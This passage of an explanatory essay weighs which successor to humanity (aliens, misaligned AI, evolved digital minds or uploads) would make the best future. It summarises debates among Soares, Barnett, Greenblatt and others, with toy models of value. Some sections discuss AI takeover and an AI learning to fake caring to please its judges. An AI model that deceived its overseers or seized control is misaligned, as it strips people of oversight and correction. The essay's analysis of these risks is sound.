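| Companies | Technology firms that prize science, speed and measurement | Regard for evidence and achievement |
| Individuals | Clever, wealthy, well-connected people, many of whom seek power or status | Ambition, which may come at other people's expense |

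Riché adds several ways separate species could converge on similar values. Pleasure probably accompanies whatever used to help a species survive and reproduce, such as eating rich food or protecting its young, and suffering accompanies starvation, isolation and injury. Cooperation can evolve through help between relatives, repeated exchanges, reputation, clusters of cooperative neighbours, and competition between groups. Culture can then influence genetic evolution, so if a society's norms affect who has children, its members may gradually become tamer.

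Economic problems could also push other civilisations toward values like ours. Any civilisation that builds large shared projects has to deal with members who take the benefits without doing the work, so it will probably develop norms that punish them. Anyone who delegates a task needs to be able to trust whoever does it, which favours honesty and accountability. Repeated dealings favour reciprocity and proportionate punishment.

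Finally, some civilisations never reach the stars. Those that cooperate badly may destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons, or ruin their climate. Those that develop slowly may exhaust their resources or stop supporting science. Riché expects these filters to remove some uncooperative species, but thinks they matter much less than the competitions.

Riché thinks founders are more alike than people usually assume, though he doesn't expect them to have human values. He starts from a "mediocrity principle", under which we should expect all civilisations to produce similar value unless we have information that distinguishes ours from the others. Because forecasts of the far future are so poor, he would need evidence that humans are very unusual before moving far from that view. He presents only the case for similarity and leaves the arguments against it for later.

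The narrowing seems to apply more to how civilisations work than to what they want. The Babyeaters keep their agreements and live in peace, and they came to eat their young by solving a free-rider problem. On Riché's account they would be strong candidates to reach the stars, though not with bodies made of crystal. The economic arguments also apply to AI systems that have to deal with each other. If reciprocity and honesty come from game theory, these systems could acquire them too, so aliens have an advantage over AI only in the similarities that come from bodies, reproduction and childhood.

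The mediocrity principle is reasonable if we judge every civilisation by some impartial measure. But if we judge by what humans would want on reflection, humans have an obvious advantage over a random species, however ordinary they are.

Riché also lists, without endorsing it, the argument that humans are unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, and may therefore be unusually compassionate compared with other species that build civilisations. This argument is weak because, if only very cooperative species build civilisations, those other species would also stand out among the animals on their home planets.

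### AI systems learn from people

Unlike aliens, the language models behind today's chatbots learn from human writing. They begin their training by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and developers then train them further to give answers that people approve of. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues that an AI's preferences will probably be similar, though not identical, to those implicit in its training data, and he sees little reason to expect anything as perverse as a desire for paperclips. The training data is full of human ideas about what is worth having, and an AI whose alignment failed would have started from much the same data as one whose alignment succeeded.

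This is a serious challenge to Soares, who in 2022 described developers training AI to "be good at these games". His description fits systems that begin by imitating people less well than systems that learn entirely by playing. However, developers have since added a lot of training that rewards language models for completing tasks such as programming and mathematics, which brings the models somewhat closer to his description.

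Barnett grants that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. To predict the next line of a cruel letter, a model has to learn what cruelty is and how cruel people write, and the same goes for a kind letter. Training on human text therefore teaches it about many characters without determining which of them, if any, it will resemble. A second stage, training for approval, is supposed to determine that, and most of Barnett's case that AIs will have preferences similar to ours depends on how deeply this stage shapes them.

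Paul Christiano takes a position in between. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a LessWrong discussion, he finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice to people, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. Soares has argued against this, and the discussion began because its author thought the dispute was unresolved. The answer could decide whether anyone now alive survives an AI takeover, but it would have little effect on the ranking of successors, because an AI that left humans a thousandth of the reachable universe and wasted the rest would score at most 0.001.

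### Measuring the values of language models

Researchers can ask language models about their values, which nobody can do with aliens. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the largest of the recent experiments, tested whether a model's preferences change with the job it is given. It collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models in five deployment contexts.

The researchers turned these choices into utilities with a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of each outcome as an average μ with some random variation σ around it. The chance that a model picks A over B is then

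$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model picks A almost every time, A must have a much higher average. If it picks each about half the time, the averages must be close.

The models' order of preference among 50 outcomes of different kinds stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the exchange rates (how much of one outcome a model would give up for another) shifted by large factors. In a separate test with 15 countries and six traits, changing the context moved many countries up or down the rankings.

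A stable ranking of values may be good enough for an assistant that answers questions, but the exchange rates between those values matter more for a successor. An AI might always rank happy lives above beautiful sculptures, yet treat one happy life as worth two sculptures in one context and two million in another. If it had a galaxy's resources to divide, it might build very different civilisations in the two contexts.

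*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found more consistency. The ten models it tested, from American and Chinese companies, had similar value profiles. The researchers had five leading models rewrite the prompts to see whether wording affected the results. Rewording had a moderate effect on how the models described their own values and very little on the tasks in which they made decisions guided by values. In another check, four models repeated a task with different target values, and their performance had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of only 2.1%.

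*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It gave two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the same questions five times each with unchanged settings. On more than half of the questions in a subjective task, a model didn't give the same answer all five times, although both models were highly consistent in mathematics. But the subjective task was to predict which emoji goes with a tweet, which has little to do with values. The test is also strict. A model that gives one answer 85% of the time will give it in all five runs only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), so it would look inconsistent on most questions despite having a clear preference on each.

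Together, these experiments suggest that language models have fairly stable broad preferences but make trade-offs that depend a lot on the setting. Humans are inconsistent too, so this doesn't make the models alien, but it's hard to predict which of these trade-offs an AI would make if it were in charge.

### Would the same values govern an AI in control?

All these experiments record what models say or choose in tests, where little depends on the answer. An AI that controlled the reachable universe would face choices unlike any in its training, and nobody could correct it.

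An AI can also learn what its judges want to hear. Soares quotes a scenario in which a system suddenly seems to settle into good behaviour once it understands people well enough to predict which answers they will reward. At that point, an AI that had come to care about people would look the same from outside as one that had learned to imitate caring. To tell them apart, researchers may have to look inside the network or find situations in which the two would act differently.

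Measuring the answers better doesn't solve this. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), ten models each answered a 40-item values questionnaire and gave 1,440 responses to situations in which values conflict. GPT-4o scored the results, and its questionnaire scores correlated with the models' self-ratings at 0.874 on average. This is good evidence that GPT-4o mostly interprets the answers correctly, but both sets of scores still come from what the models wrote.

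Human desires are only loosely linked to reproduction, which gives another reason for caution. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future it created would not be particularly good. The AI might behave well in familiar conditions, as our ancestors reproduced well in theirs, but new technology would let it satisfy its actual desires without doing good, much as contraception lets people have sex without having children.

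So the experiments are better evidence of what AI systems understand than of what they would do with power. Barnett is probably right that AI will understand human values far better than any alien could, and that this makes it easier to give an AI those values. But a successor also has to be motivated by those values, and, as Greenblatt argued to Barnett, an AI takeover would itself be evidence that the AI is not.

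### Could people evolve a successor?

If evolution produces better values than training does, perhaps people could evolve an AI instead of training one. One writer has proposed simulating the conditions that shaped human values and letting a new species of digital minds evolve in them. After about 25 hours of thought, the writer gave the proposal less than a 20% chance of being a good idea, and offered it as a backup in case alignment proves impossible.

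The plan's first step is to work out which features of our history were necessary for values at least half as good as extrapolated human values. Candidates include brains that grow from genes, the ability to ask others what they think, and lasting bonds between couples. The author thinks there may be fewer than a hundred such features. Developers would then evolve minds in a simulation with as many of these features as their resources allowed, and raise those minds to superintelligence. They could also breed the last simulated generations for cooperation, caution and moral concern for a wide range of beings, as people bred dogs from wolves.

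The plan assumes that the process that made our values is more robust than the values themselves. Yudkowsky has described aliens who share every human value except a dislike of boredom, and who therefore spend eternity repeating a single peak experience. Removing one item from a list of values could be disastrous. A small change to the conditions of evolution might do less harm, because the resulting creatures could still come to dislike boredom. But if human values depend on thousands of accidents, nobody could identify all of those accidents, and the plan would fail.

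Another problem is that a simulation would need much more computing power than ordinary training, even though it could cut out many of the inefficiencies of natural evolution. The author thinks developers might agree to use the method if it cost three times as much, but is much less hopeful that they would if it cost a thousand times as much.

Soares expects almost no progress from approaches like putting many AI systems in a big pen and rewarding them for multiplying. He says developers who try this will still get AI systems that kill everyone. Digital minds have a very different architecture from brains, so the same pressures could give them different values. He also expects the developers to build the pen wrong in many ways without noticing. Even a perfect copy of evolution would at best produce something like a random alien, and he admits that his preference for aliens over misaligned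 AI could easily be mistaken.

Suppose that aligned AI is worth 1 and that a failed attempt at either aligning an AI or evolving a successor is worth nothing. If evolving a successor has a 40% chance of working and the result is worth 0.5, the plan has an expected value of 0.2, so it is better than trying to align an AI only if alignment has less than a 20% chance of success. If the evolved successor is worth 0.057, the illustrative score for aliens that follows from Soares's odds, alignment's chance of success would have to be below about 2.3%. The plan therefore appeals mainly to people who are very pessimistic about alignment and optimistic about aliens. These figures also leave out possible harm to the simulated creatures. Natural selection works through early death and failure, so if the creatures could feel, the developers would be responsible for a great deal of suffering before the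 successor took control.

### Why partial overlap can make things worse

Shared concerns make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, which is why Soares admits that a random alien world could be worse than a random AI world. A simple formula shows when the alien world would be worse.

Let w stand for how strongly a successor's goals involve the things that humans care about. Suppose that it promotes those things with probability p and otherwise acts against them, and that the harm it does then is M times as large as the good it would have done. Its expected value is

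$$EV=w\,\bigl[p-M(1-p)\bigr]$$

Suppose p is 0.9, and compare an alien species with a w of 0.5 to an AI with a w of 0.01. If M is 1, the alien's future is worth 0.4 on average and the AI's 0.008. If the worst experiences are so much worse than the best ones are good that M is 20, the figures become −0.55 and −0.011, and the AI is the safer choice. The order changes when M reaches 9. A larger w multiplies the possible gains and losses equally, so greater overlap is an improvement only if the bracket is positive.

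Soares expects both the best and the worst non-human outcomes to come from conscious aliens. Species that evolved consciousness are much more likely to have goals that involve it, and conscious states can be far better or far worse than unconscious ones. He thinks sadistic species are fairly rare, although he notes that humans are a conscious species with some sadism.

Partly shared values can also lead to harm without any sadism. The Babyeaters in *Three Worlds Collide* aren't trying to be cruel, but an indifferent machine would never have created the children they eat. The story's other alien species, the Super Happy People, want to abolish suffering. Most humans would share that aim to some extent, but these aliens plan to achieve it by altering human minds.

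A civilisation that cares about suffering faces another danger in conflict, because an enemy can threaten to torture people and may carry out the threat. That threat wouldn't work on a paperclip maximiser, which doesn't care whether people suffer. Riché records a version of this worry about humans, that our civilisation may cause more suffering than others because its enemies could target what we value.

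The same reasoning applies to AI trained on human text. If Barnett is right that such systems will take many of their preferences from us, they have a higher w than the paperclip maximiser and more capacity to do deliberate harm. His argument would then raise the expected value of an AI successor only for people who think its inherited concern for others is likely enough to outweigh its inherited cruelty.

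## Could a successor with different values still make a good future?

Soares expects a better future from aliens than from misaligned AI because he thinks aliens' values would overlap more with ours. But overlap would matter less if the universe could be full of good things without anyone in charge trying to produce them, or if an AI with strange values could still care about making minds happy. Barnett takes both possibilities seriously, and he concludes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that misaligned AI isn't clearly worse than aligned AI by a utilitarian standard.

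### Barnett's argument

Barnett applies total utilitarianism to everything that will ever happen. His case has four premises:

1. Utilitarianism doesn't favour human preferences. On one version a being matters if it is conscious, and on another it matters if it has preferences. On neither version does it have to be human.
2. Misaligned AI systems may well be conscious, even if their goals look arbitrary to us. A person can get real satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and an AI might get it from making a paperclip.
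3. Few humans aim at filling the universe with happy minds, so an AI that shared human aims wouldn't put much effort into it either.
4. AI that serves humans will mostly serve their wants as consumers. Whether it is conscious will then depend on whether conscious workers are cheaper than unconscious ones, and the same would be true in an economy that served AI consumers.

In support of the third premise, Barnett points out that most people say little about wanting more conscious beings to exist, apart from children of their own. When people create conscious beings in huge numbers, it is usually for another purpose, such as producing meat. Some common moral feelings also count against the utilitarian goal. For example, most people want to keep wild places wild. An AI that didn't care about wilderness might cover it with data centres running enormous numbers of conscious minds, which a total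 utilitarian could count as an improvement.

Barnett concludes that alignment could turn out to be good or bad by this standard, and he sees no strong reason to expect it to be good. In the discussion under the essay, he put the chance that it is bad above 30%, and perhaps above 40%.

He was partly answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of almost everything else. If an asteroid killed everyone, the galaxies might go unused forever, but an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to use them. For a utilitarian, the size of the loss would then depend on what the AI used them for.

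Barnett grants that alignment is clearly valuable on two other moral views. One values the survival of the human species for its own sake, which he rejects as speciesist. The other, which he finds much more attractive, gives priority to people who are alive now or soon will be. Someone who holds the first view might accept withholding a cure for ageing for a century, even though billions would die, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The second view favours releasing the cure, and Barnett suspects that delaying AI harms present people on balance unless AI has at least a one-in-three chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad. Neither view offers much guidance on what a successor should do with distant galaxies, so they don't settle the ranking.

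### Value on purpose and value by accident

Greenblatt replied that Barnett had left out most of what a utilitarian should care about. He expected by-product value (good that arises while someone pursues something else) to be tiny compared with deliberate value (good that someone aimed at). For the same amount of computing, a mind designed to have a wonderful life could contain far more value than one that was designed to run a warehouse and happens to enjoy the work a little.

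Here is an example with invented numbers. A civilisation spends 99% of its resources on ordinary economic activity, and each unit of resources produces one unit of value by accident. The other 1% belongs to people who are trying to create as much value as they can, and they get 1,000 units of value from each unit of resources. If d is the share of resources that people use deliberately, the average value per unit is

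$$V=1000\,d+(1-d)$$

With d at 1%, V is 10 + 0.99, or about 11, and the deliberate share supplies 91% of it. If nobody used anything deliberately, V would be 1, so two successors with the same kind of economy could differ in value by a factor of eleven because one contains a few people with unusual goals. The deliberate share contributes more than everything else once d passes about 0.1%.

The result depends on the factor of 1,000. If deliberate use were only ten times as productive, the 1% would add 0.1 to the 0.99 from ordinary activity, and Barnett would be right to concentrate on by-products. Greenblatt didn't estimate the ratio. He relied on the observation that people usually get much more of a thing by trying to make it than by getting it as a by-product. This seems right for most products, and it's hard to see why happy minds would be an exception.

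The best possible V is 1,000, so the civilisation in the example achieves only 1.1% of what it could. Greenblatt expects the deliberate share to grow as people become wiser and richer, and he also expects trade to help. For example, if 10% of people want vast amounts of computing for altruistic purposes and 90% want status, the status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and sell their computing power cheaply to the altruists. If the altruists ended up with 60% of the resources that matter to them, V would be about 600.

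Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts too. An AI that gives itself extremely intense pleasure creates as much utilitarian value as one that gives the same pleasure to someone else, so he saw no reason to treat consumption as negligible. He added that alignment might make a small human population very rich, while unaligned AI systems might be far more numerous and each have less, and a total utilitarian could prefer the larger population.

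Greenblatt responded that ten billion people pursuing their own pleasure would be very inefficient at turning galaxies into happiness, because purely selfish people have no reason to create many others. Greenblatt also argued that AI systems trained by current methods will probably want certain things to happen in the world, rather than to have certain experiences.

Barnett is right that the motive behind a pleasure doesn't change its value. But to produce value on the scale of galaxies, someone has to want either a huge number of happy minds or enormous minds. An AI that copied itself everywhere, with every copy devoted to its own bliss, would satisfy a hedonist utilitarian. But if an AI wanted as many paperclips as possible, it would build whatever machinery made them fastest, and any happiness in that machinery would be accidental.

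By-products can also be bad. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the treatment of digital minds, imagines a ruling AI that mines asteroids with small robots. If robots that suffer whenever they miss a speck of dust are slightly better miners, the AI may build them, just as humans built factory farms. In the formula, the accidental value per unit would then be negative, and a future without deliberate value would be worse than an empty universe.

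### Who would aim at it more?

If most value comes from agents deliberately pursuing it, Barnett's argument requires misaligned AI to pursue it about as much as humans do. He thinks AI might pursue it more, since humans don't pursue it much.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered with a toy model. Take a million value systems that someone could build out of human moral concepts, one of which is utilitarianism. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, and gives them equal weight. An AI aligned with humanity then gives utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI holds some number S of the million, drawn at random. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. The expected weight is

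$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{S}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

So the aligned AI does a thousand times better, even though very few of the humans in the model are utilitarians. We know that some humans hold utilitarian values, and a successor whose values were drawn afresh probably wouldn't.

Barnett didn't accept that AI values would be like a random draw. He said creating lots of good experiences is a fairly simple idea that many kinds of mind might come up with, especially if they learned from human writing. He also asked whether Shah had the same worry about future generations of humans, since utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred years ago and people might have dropped it five hundred years from now. Shah said he did, but less, because he has much more in common with future humans than with misaligned AI.

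Shah thought the important question was why any humans are utilitarians. If the only reason is that the idea is simple, AI systems may well find it too. But he thought the explanation probably also involves human pleasure, pain and empathy, which an AI might not share. Barnett conceded that there are some weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than misaligned AI, but he objected to people treating them as enough to justify hugely consequential decisions.

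Late in this exchange, it became clear that they had been picturing different kinds of AI. By "unaligned", Barnett meant an AI that doesn't share its makers' or users' exact preferences, just as an employee doesn't share an employer's. He assumed that developers would still train it to be helpful and to fit into human society. Shah said that alignment might have gone pretty well in such a world. The misaligned AI in the ranking takes permanent control, so Barnett's optimism applies much less naturally to it.

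In the same discussion, Greenblatt roughly guessed that he would lose a factor of 5 to 20 in value, by his own lights, if other humans decided what to do with the universe, and a factor of 20 to 100 if unaligned AI did. If his own considered judgement scores 1, humans would score 0.05 to 0.2 and AI would score 0.01 to 0.05. AI's score is 25% of humans' if we compare the optimistic figures and 20% if we compare the pessimistic ones, which fits the 10–30% he had given a few months earlier.

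Greenblatt also pointed out an odd consequence of Barnett's position. If humans are going to waste nearly all their resources on consumption, a utilitarian should be very keen to persuade humanity to hand most of those resources to a carefully designed successor whose moral views almost everyone could accept. Pessimism about humans is a much stronger reason to choose a successor very carefully than to be relaxed about whichever AI happens to escape control.

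### Do aliens and AI systems feel anything?

Soares would most firmly reject Barnett's second premise, that misaligned AI may be conscious. He puts the chance that many alien species are sentient at a third or a quarter, but he is 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly chosen superintelligences would be sentient. His reason is that a powerful optimiser has to model the world, search through possible plans and carry out the best one, and he sees nothing in those tasks that requires experience.

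His figures still leave some room for conscious AI. Even if every superintelligence were conscious in the 10% of cases where he is wrong, the overall chance for a random one would be at most

$$0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 1\approx 0.11$$

Barnett thinks consciousness is much more common. His main evidence is the octopus, which many people believe is conscious. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was an extremely primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and their brains share almost no inherited structures. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. Barnett expects AI systems that have to cope with a complicated physical world to face similar pressure to develop consciousness.

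The octopus seems to be better evidence about aliens than about AI. Octopuses and humans both have neurons, bodies that can be injured and a long history of natural selection. Aliens would probably have something similar, whereas an AI in a data centre has none of these. Anyone who finds the octopus example persuasive should therefore consider raising the odds Soares gives aliens.

Shah suggested that AI systems might not need pleasure or pain because they learn differently from animals. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, so it may need pleasure and pain as signals it can use immediately. In gradient descent, a separate training program calculates how well the network did and adjusts its connections, and the network never receives the score as something it could feel. Shah gave roughly a 20% chance that something like this is right, though he called the number very made-up.

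Theories of consciousness conflict over whether machines can be conscious, so they don't settle the matter. Barnett relies on theories that explain consciousness by how a system processes information. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised parts at once, which a computer could also do. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of whatever does the processing. Its supporters conclude that even a perfect simulation of a brain, such as an upload, would feel nothing if it ran on an ordinary computer.

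Recent work has not closed this gap. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, and that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current path. That same year, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues recommended working out which features each scientific theory would lead us to expect in a conscious machine, then checking AI systems for them. This method can help people who already accept a theory decide how confident to be about a particular system, but it can't help anyone choose between theories. Asking the systems doesn't help much either, since they learned to talk about feelings from people who have them.

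Some philosophers avoid the problem by denying that a being has to be conscious to matter morally. If desires are enough, an AI civilisation that gets what it wants could be valuable even if nobody in it feels anything. We would then need to know which systems have the right kind of desires. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, for example, but hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by preventing this.

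As Christiano argued, what a ruler wants matters most, so the successor's own experience matters less for the ranking than this debate might suggest. Soares's doubts about machine consciousness therefore don't cap the value of an AI future at 0.11. They are still a reason to think a good future is less likely, because an AI that enjoyed nothing itself would have to get an interest in happiness from somewhere else, such as its training data.

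### How much does a near miss lose?

A successor might aim at good lives and still have a slightly wrong idea of what they are. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile, meaning that a mind could have nearly all of our values, lack one, and make a future worth almost nothing. His example is aliens who lack only our dislike of boredom. He claimed that there is more than one value whose loss would be this destructive, but not that the loss of any value would be. He concluded that a future has to inherit human values in detail to be worth much.

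MacAskill and Moorhouse give the idea a mathematical form. They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and not their sum. A civilisation that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73. Multiplying the five gives

$$0.9^4\times 0.05\approx 0.033$$

A universe of happy, free people who are all identical might be like this. A universe with every kind of good life might also be like this if its society never noticed that its digital workers were miserable.

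If the five factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected value of their product is only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the best 0.1% score about 0.48 or more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many things a civilisation could get wrong without anyone in it complaining. It might stay too small, create too many short lives, or give digital minds the wrong rights.

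Barnett could reply that a simple value isn't fragile in this way. A hedonist utilitarian cares only about happiness, so an AI that values happiness doesn't need to get a long list of other values right. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even on a simple view, some ways of using resources are probably much better than nearly all the others. In one survey they cite, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, since people can't reliably measure the intensity of their own experiences, but minds unlike ours may have a much wider range of intensity. Greenblatt guessed that two successors who were both trying to maximise good experiences could easily differ by a factor of 100 in how much good they produced with the same amount of computing.

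A successor with different values might also make a good future if value has a ceiling. It could then get close to the ceiling by using a lot of resources, even if it used them badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this works only for a narrow range of views. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any aliens beyond our reach, our descendants' contribution is so small that the ceiling makes no practical difference to it. If the ceiling applies only to the difference our descendants make, the outcome depends on how we combine good and bad things.

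Suppose we count good and bad separately and weigh them equally, and that a happy society around a single star gets us halfway to the ceiling on value. There are about 10²² stars within reach. Filling all of them with happy societies would add at most another half, while one star system's worth of misery would subtract a half. The future would therefore stop being mostly great if just one part in 10²² went to bad things. We could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, but then adding one happy solar system to an evenly balanced universe could turn it from worthless into mostly great, which seems just as strange.

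The multiplication model is the weaker part of the case. It treats the factors as independent, although a civilisation wise enough to get one difficult moral question right is more likely to get the next one right as well. At the opposite extreme, where a single level of wisdom u determines all five scores, the expected value is

$$\int_0^1 u^5\,du=\tfrac{1}{6}\approx 0.17$$

This is more than five times the figure for independent factors. A high score on one factor may also make up for a low score on another. If value is closer to a sum than a product, the civilisation that scored 0.73 on average is worth about 0.73. The model doesn't show whether a sum or a product is right. Most people would agree that certain flaws, such as having no conscious minds, reduce the value to nothing, but they would probably disagree about how many other flaws do.

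### Do human futures miss too?

If value is fragile, human control doesn't guarantee a good future either. Yudkowsky used fragility to warn about AI that doesn't inherit human values in detail. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to futures in which humanity survives and gets most of what it wants. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill reports that he once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering arguments that people might deliberately steer towards the best futures, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%.

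The best future isn't necessarily unlikely, even if it is a narrow target. Very few ways of arranging metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. The chance of reaching the best future likewise depends on whether people will try to make it and whether they will agree on what it is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will agree, partly because rival accounts of wellbeing will favour different things once everyone is healthy and rich. They compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot and are still close together, but may not be after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct everyone's factual mistakes and still lead people with different starting points to different conclusions.

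Past moral progress is not very reassuring. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of those things, and a future society might design digital minds that never complain. The history that gave us our values also shaped how we judge them, so we would probably approve of our values whichever direction history had taken.

Greenblatt is optimistic about human reflection. He expects thoughtful people to converge substantially as they become much smarter, based on what he calls broad intuitions and some vague historical analysis. Barnett sees no good evidence for this. He suspects that people credit humanity with virtues, such as growing kinder as it grows richer, because they want them to be real. He also asked why someone who trusts other humans to reflect on morality wouldn't trust AI systems to do the same. Greenblatt answered that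 he'd be happy with any mind that reached the same conclusions, but that he expects fewer AI systems than humans to reach them.

So fragility lowers the score of every candidate, including humans whose AI does what they ask, but it lowers them by the same factor only if they are equally likely to hit the target. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if they arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. If there is a correct view that any careful thinker would eventually find, it may not matter much which successor looks for it. But if the target is whatever humans would want after reflection, humans start much closer to it, and a misaligned AI would need to have values very close to human ones.

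MacAskill and Moorhouse place most of their hope in a partial success, where some people hold the right view and trade with everybody else. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* summarises the position that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people will have to try hard to bring it about. Trade may give a human civilisation an advantage over a single AI ruler even if neither has better values on average.

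Suppose there are a hundred moral views, only one of which is right, and resources are worth nothing when controlled by anyone who holds one of the others. If a hundred human groups each hold a different view and 1% of the resources, the future is certain to be worth 0.01. If a single AI holds one of the views at random, the future has a 1% chance of being worth 1, so its expected value is also 0.01. But the human groups can trade with each other. If most of them care mainly about what happens near Earth, the group with the right view might obtain half of the distant galaxies in return for its share of the nearby stars, and the future would be worth about 0.5. The single AI would have nobody to trade with. A varied society of AI systems could trade as well as humans could, provided that at least one of them held the right view.

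## Are uploads as good a successor as the people they copy?

Soares and Bensinger leave uploads out of their ranking. Writers who do rank uploads usually put them next to humans, because an exact copy of a person starts with that person's values. Nobody has to write those values down or train a machine to infer them. If Yudkowsky is right that a mind missing a single human value could waste the universe, copying a whole brain is an attractive way to keep them all.

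The LessWrong post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) treats uploading as proof that a more capable agent can share a less capable one's goals. Its author imagines running a faster copy of their own brain and expects it to still care about the same people, the same mathematical problems and the survival of the original.

Copying a person also copies their faults. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, points out that uploads would not be aligned with humans in general, or with each other, because humans aren't. An upload therefore starts out as good a successor as the person it copies, but several things could make it worse.

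Nobody had emulated a human brain by 2026. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human's. Bradley and Saad wrote in 2025 that detailed human emulations may not be feasible "for decades, if ever".

### Would the copy be conscious?

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that it would. He imagines surgeons replacing one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would have. The rest of your brain receives the same signals as before, so you behave as before. The surgeons replace a second neuron, then a third, until your whole brain is made of chips.

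If the finished brain feels nothing, your experience must have disappeared along the way. If it disappeared all at once, a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, then halfway through you would see a tomato as a faint greyish pink while sincerely believing you saw bright red. You couldn't notice the mistake, because your thinking would work just as it always had. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe, so he concludes that your experience would probably survive and that an upload with the same organisation would probably be conscious too.

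People who tie consciousness to biology can object to the first step. A neuron is a living cell that manages its own energy, repairs itself and reacts to chemicals in the surrounding tissue. Perhaps only another living cell could do everything it does, in which case the surgeons could never make the chip. Supporters of integrated information theory reject the conclusion instead. They accept that an upload on an ordinary computer would talk about its feelings and have none. Chalmers's argument shows how strange that would be but doesn't rule it out.

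An unconscious upload would still have the original's preferences, and a ruler's preferences matter more for the ranking than its own experiences do. But it would also have the original's conviction that it is conscious. Uploads might therefore sincerely reassure everybody about this, replace the last biological people with more uploads, and fill the galaxies with cities in which nobody feels anything. Someone who gives this outcome a 20% chance and considers it worthless should value an all-upload future at 80% of what it would be worth if uploads were certainly conscious. The loss would be smaller if the uploads doubted their own consciousness and set aside a large share of the stars for biological people.

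Chalmers's argument also assumes a nearly perfect copy, and the first emulations may be far from perfect. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma's mind is incoherent at first and begins to work only after the equivalent of several million years of biological processing. Engineers then put her in fake situations, some of which make her believe she has escaped. Whenever she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values.

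Bradley and Saad tell this story to show how badly developers might treat a conscious emulation. But it also undermines the reason for ranking emulations next to humans. Emma's brain resembles a human one, but her values are whatever survived the engineers' tests, not those of any particular person, which makes her more like a trained AI. And if much of the hope for human control depends on people thinking carefully before they use the stars, an emulation that can't bear to think about its values has lost much of the human advantage.

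### Choosing whom to copy

Even perfect uploads would spread the values of whoever went first. In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one reader describes meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and recalls ancestors who wanted the government to punish anyone who disagreed with their religion. The reader would consider a superhuman mind with such values as dangerous as any rogue machine. The author replies that developers should upload more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be sociopaths, the rest would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. (Giving one person control raises further problems.)

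The number of people matters for another reason. A varied society can trade its way to a much better future if at least one group in it holds the right moral view. Suppose that one person in 1,000 holds that view. If developers copy n people chosen at random, the chance of including at least one such person is

$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

This is about 1% for ten people, 63% for a thousand and more than 99.99% for ten thousand.

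Developers are unlikely to choose people to copy at random, though. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tries to predict what a society of emulations, or "ems", would be like if markets were competitive and lightly regulated. He told Gizmodo that someone could train one em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies, all based on "the very best suited human". He expects the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, to earn most of the wages. One thousand people is about one in every eight million now alive. Hanson expects the ems in these clans to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, religious and devoted to their work.

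Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks Hanson hasn't taken this selection far enough. Writing for Econlib (2016), he asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, who have hardly any personal life and will serve without complaint. In a later post (Econlib, 2016), he predicts that most ems would be "effectively slaves". He argues that humans would control which brains they copied, and that most humans wouldn't regard ems as human, so they wouldn't recognize them as human in law either.

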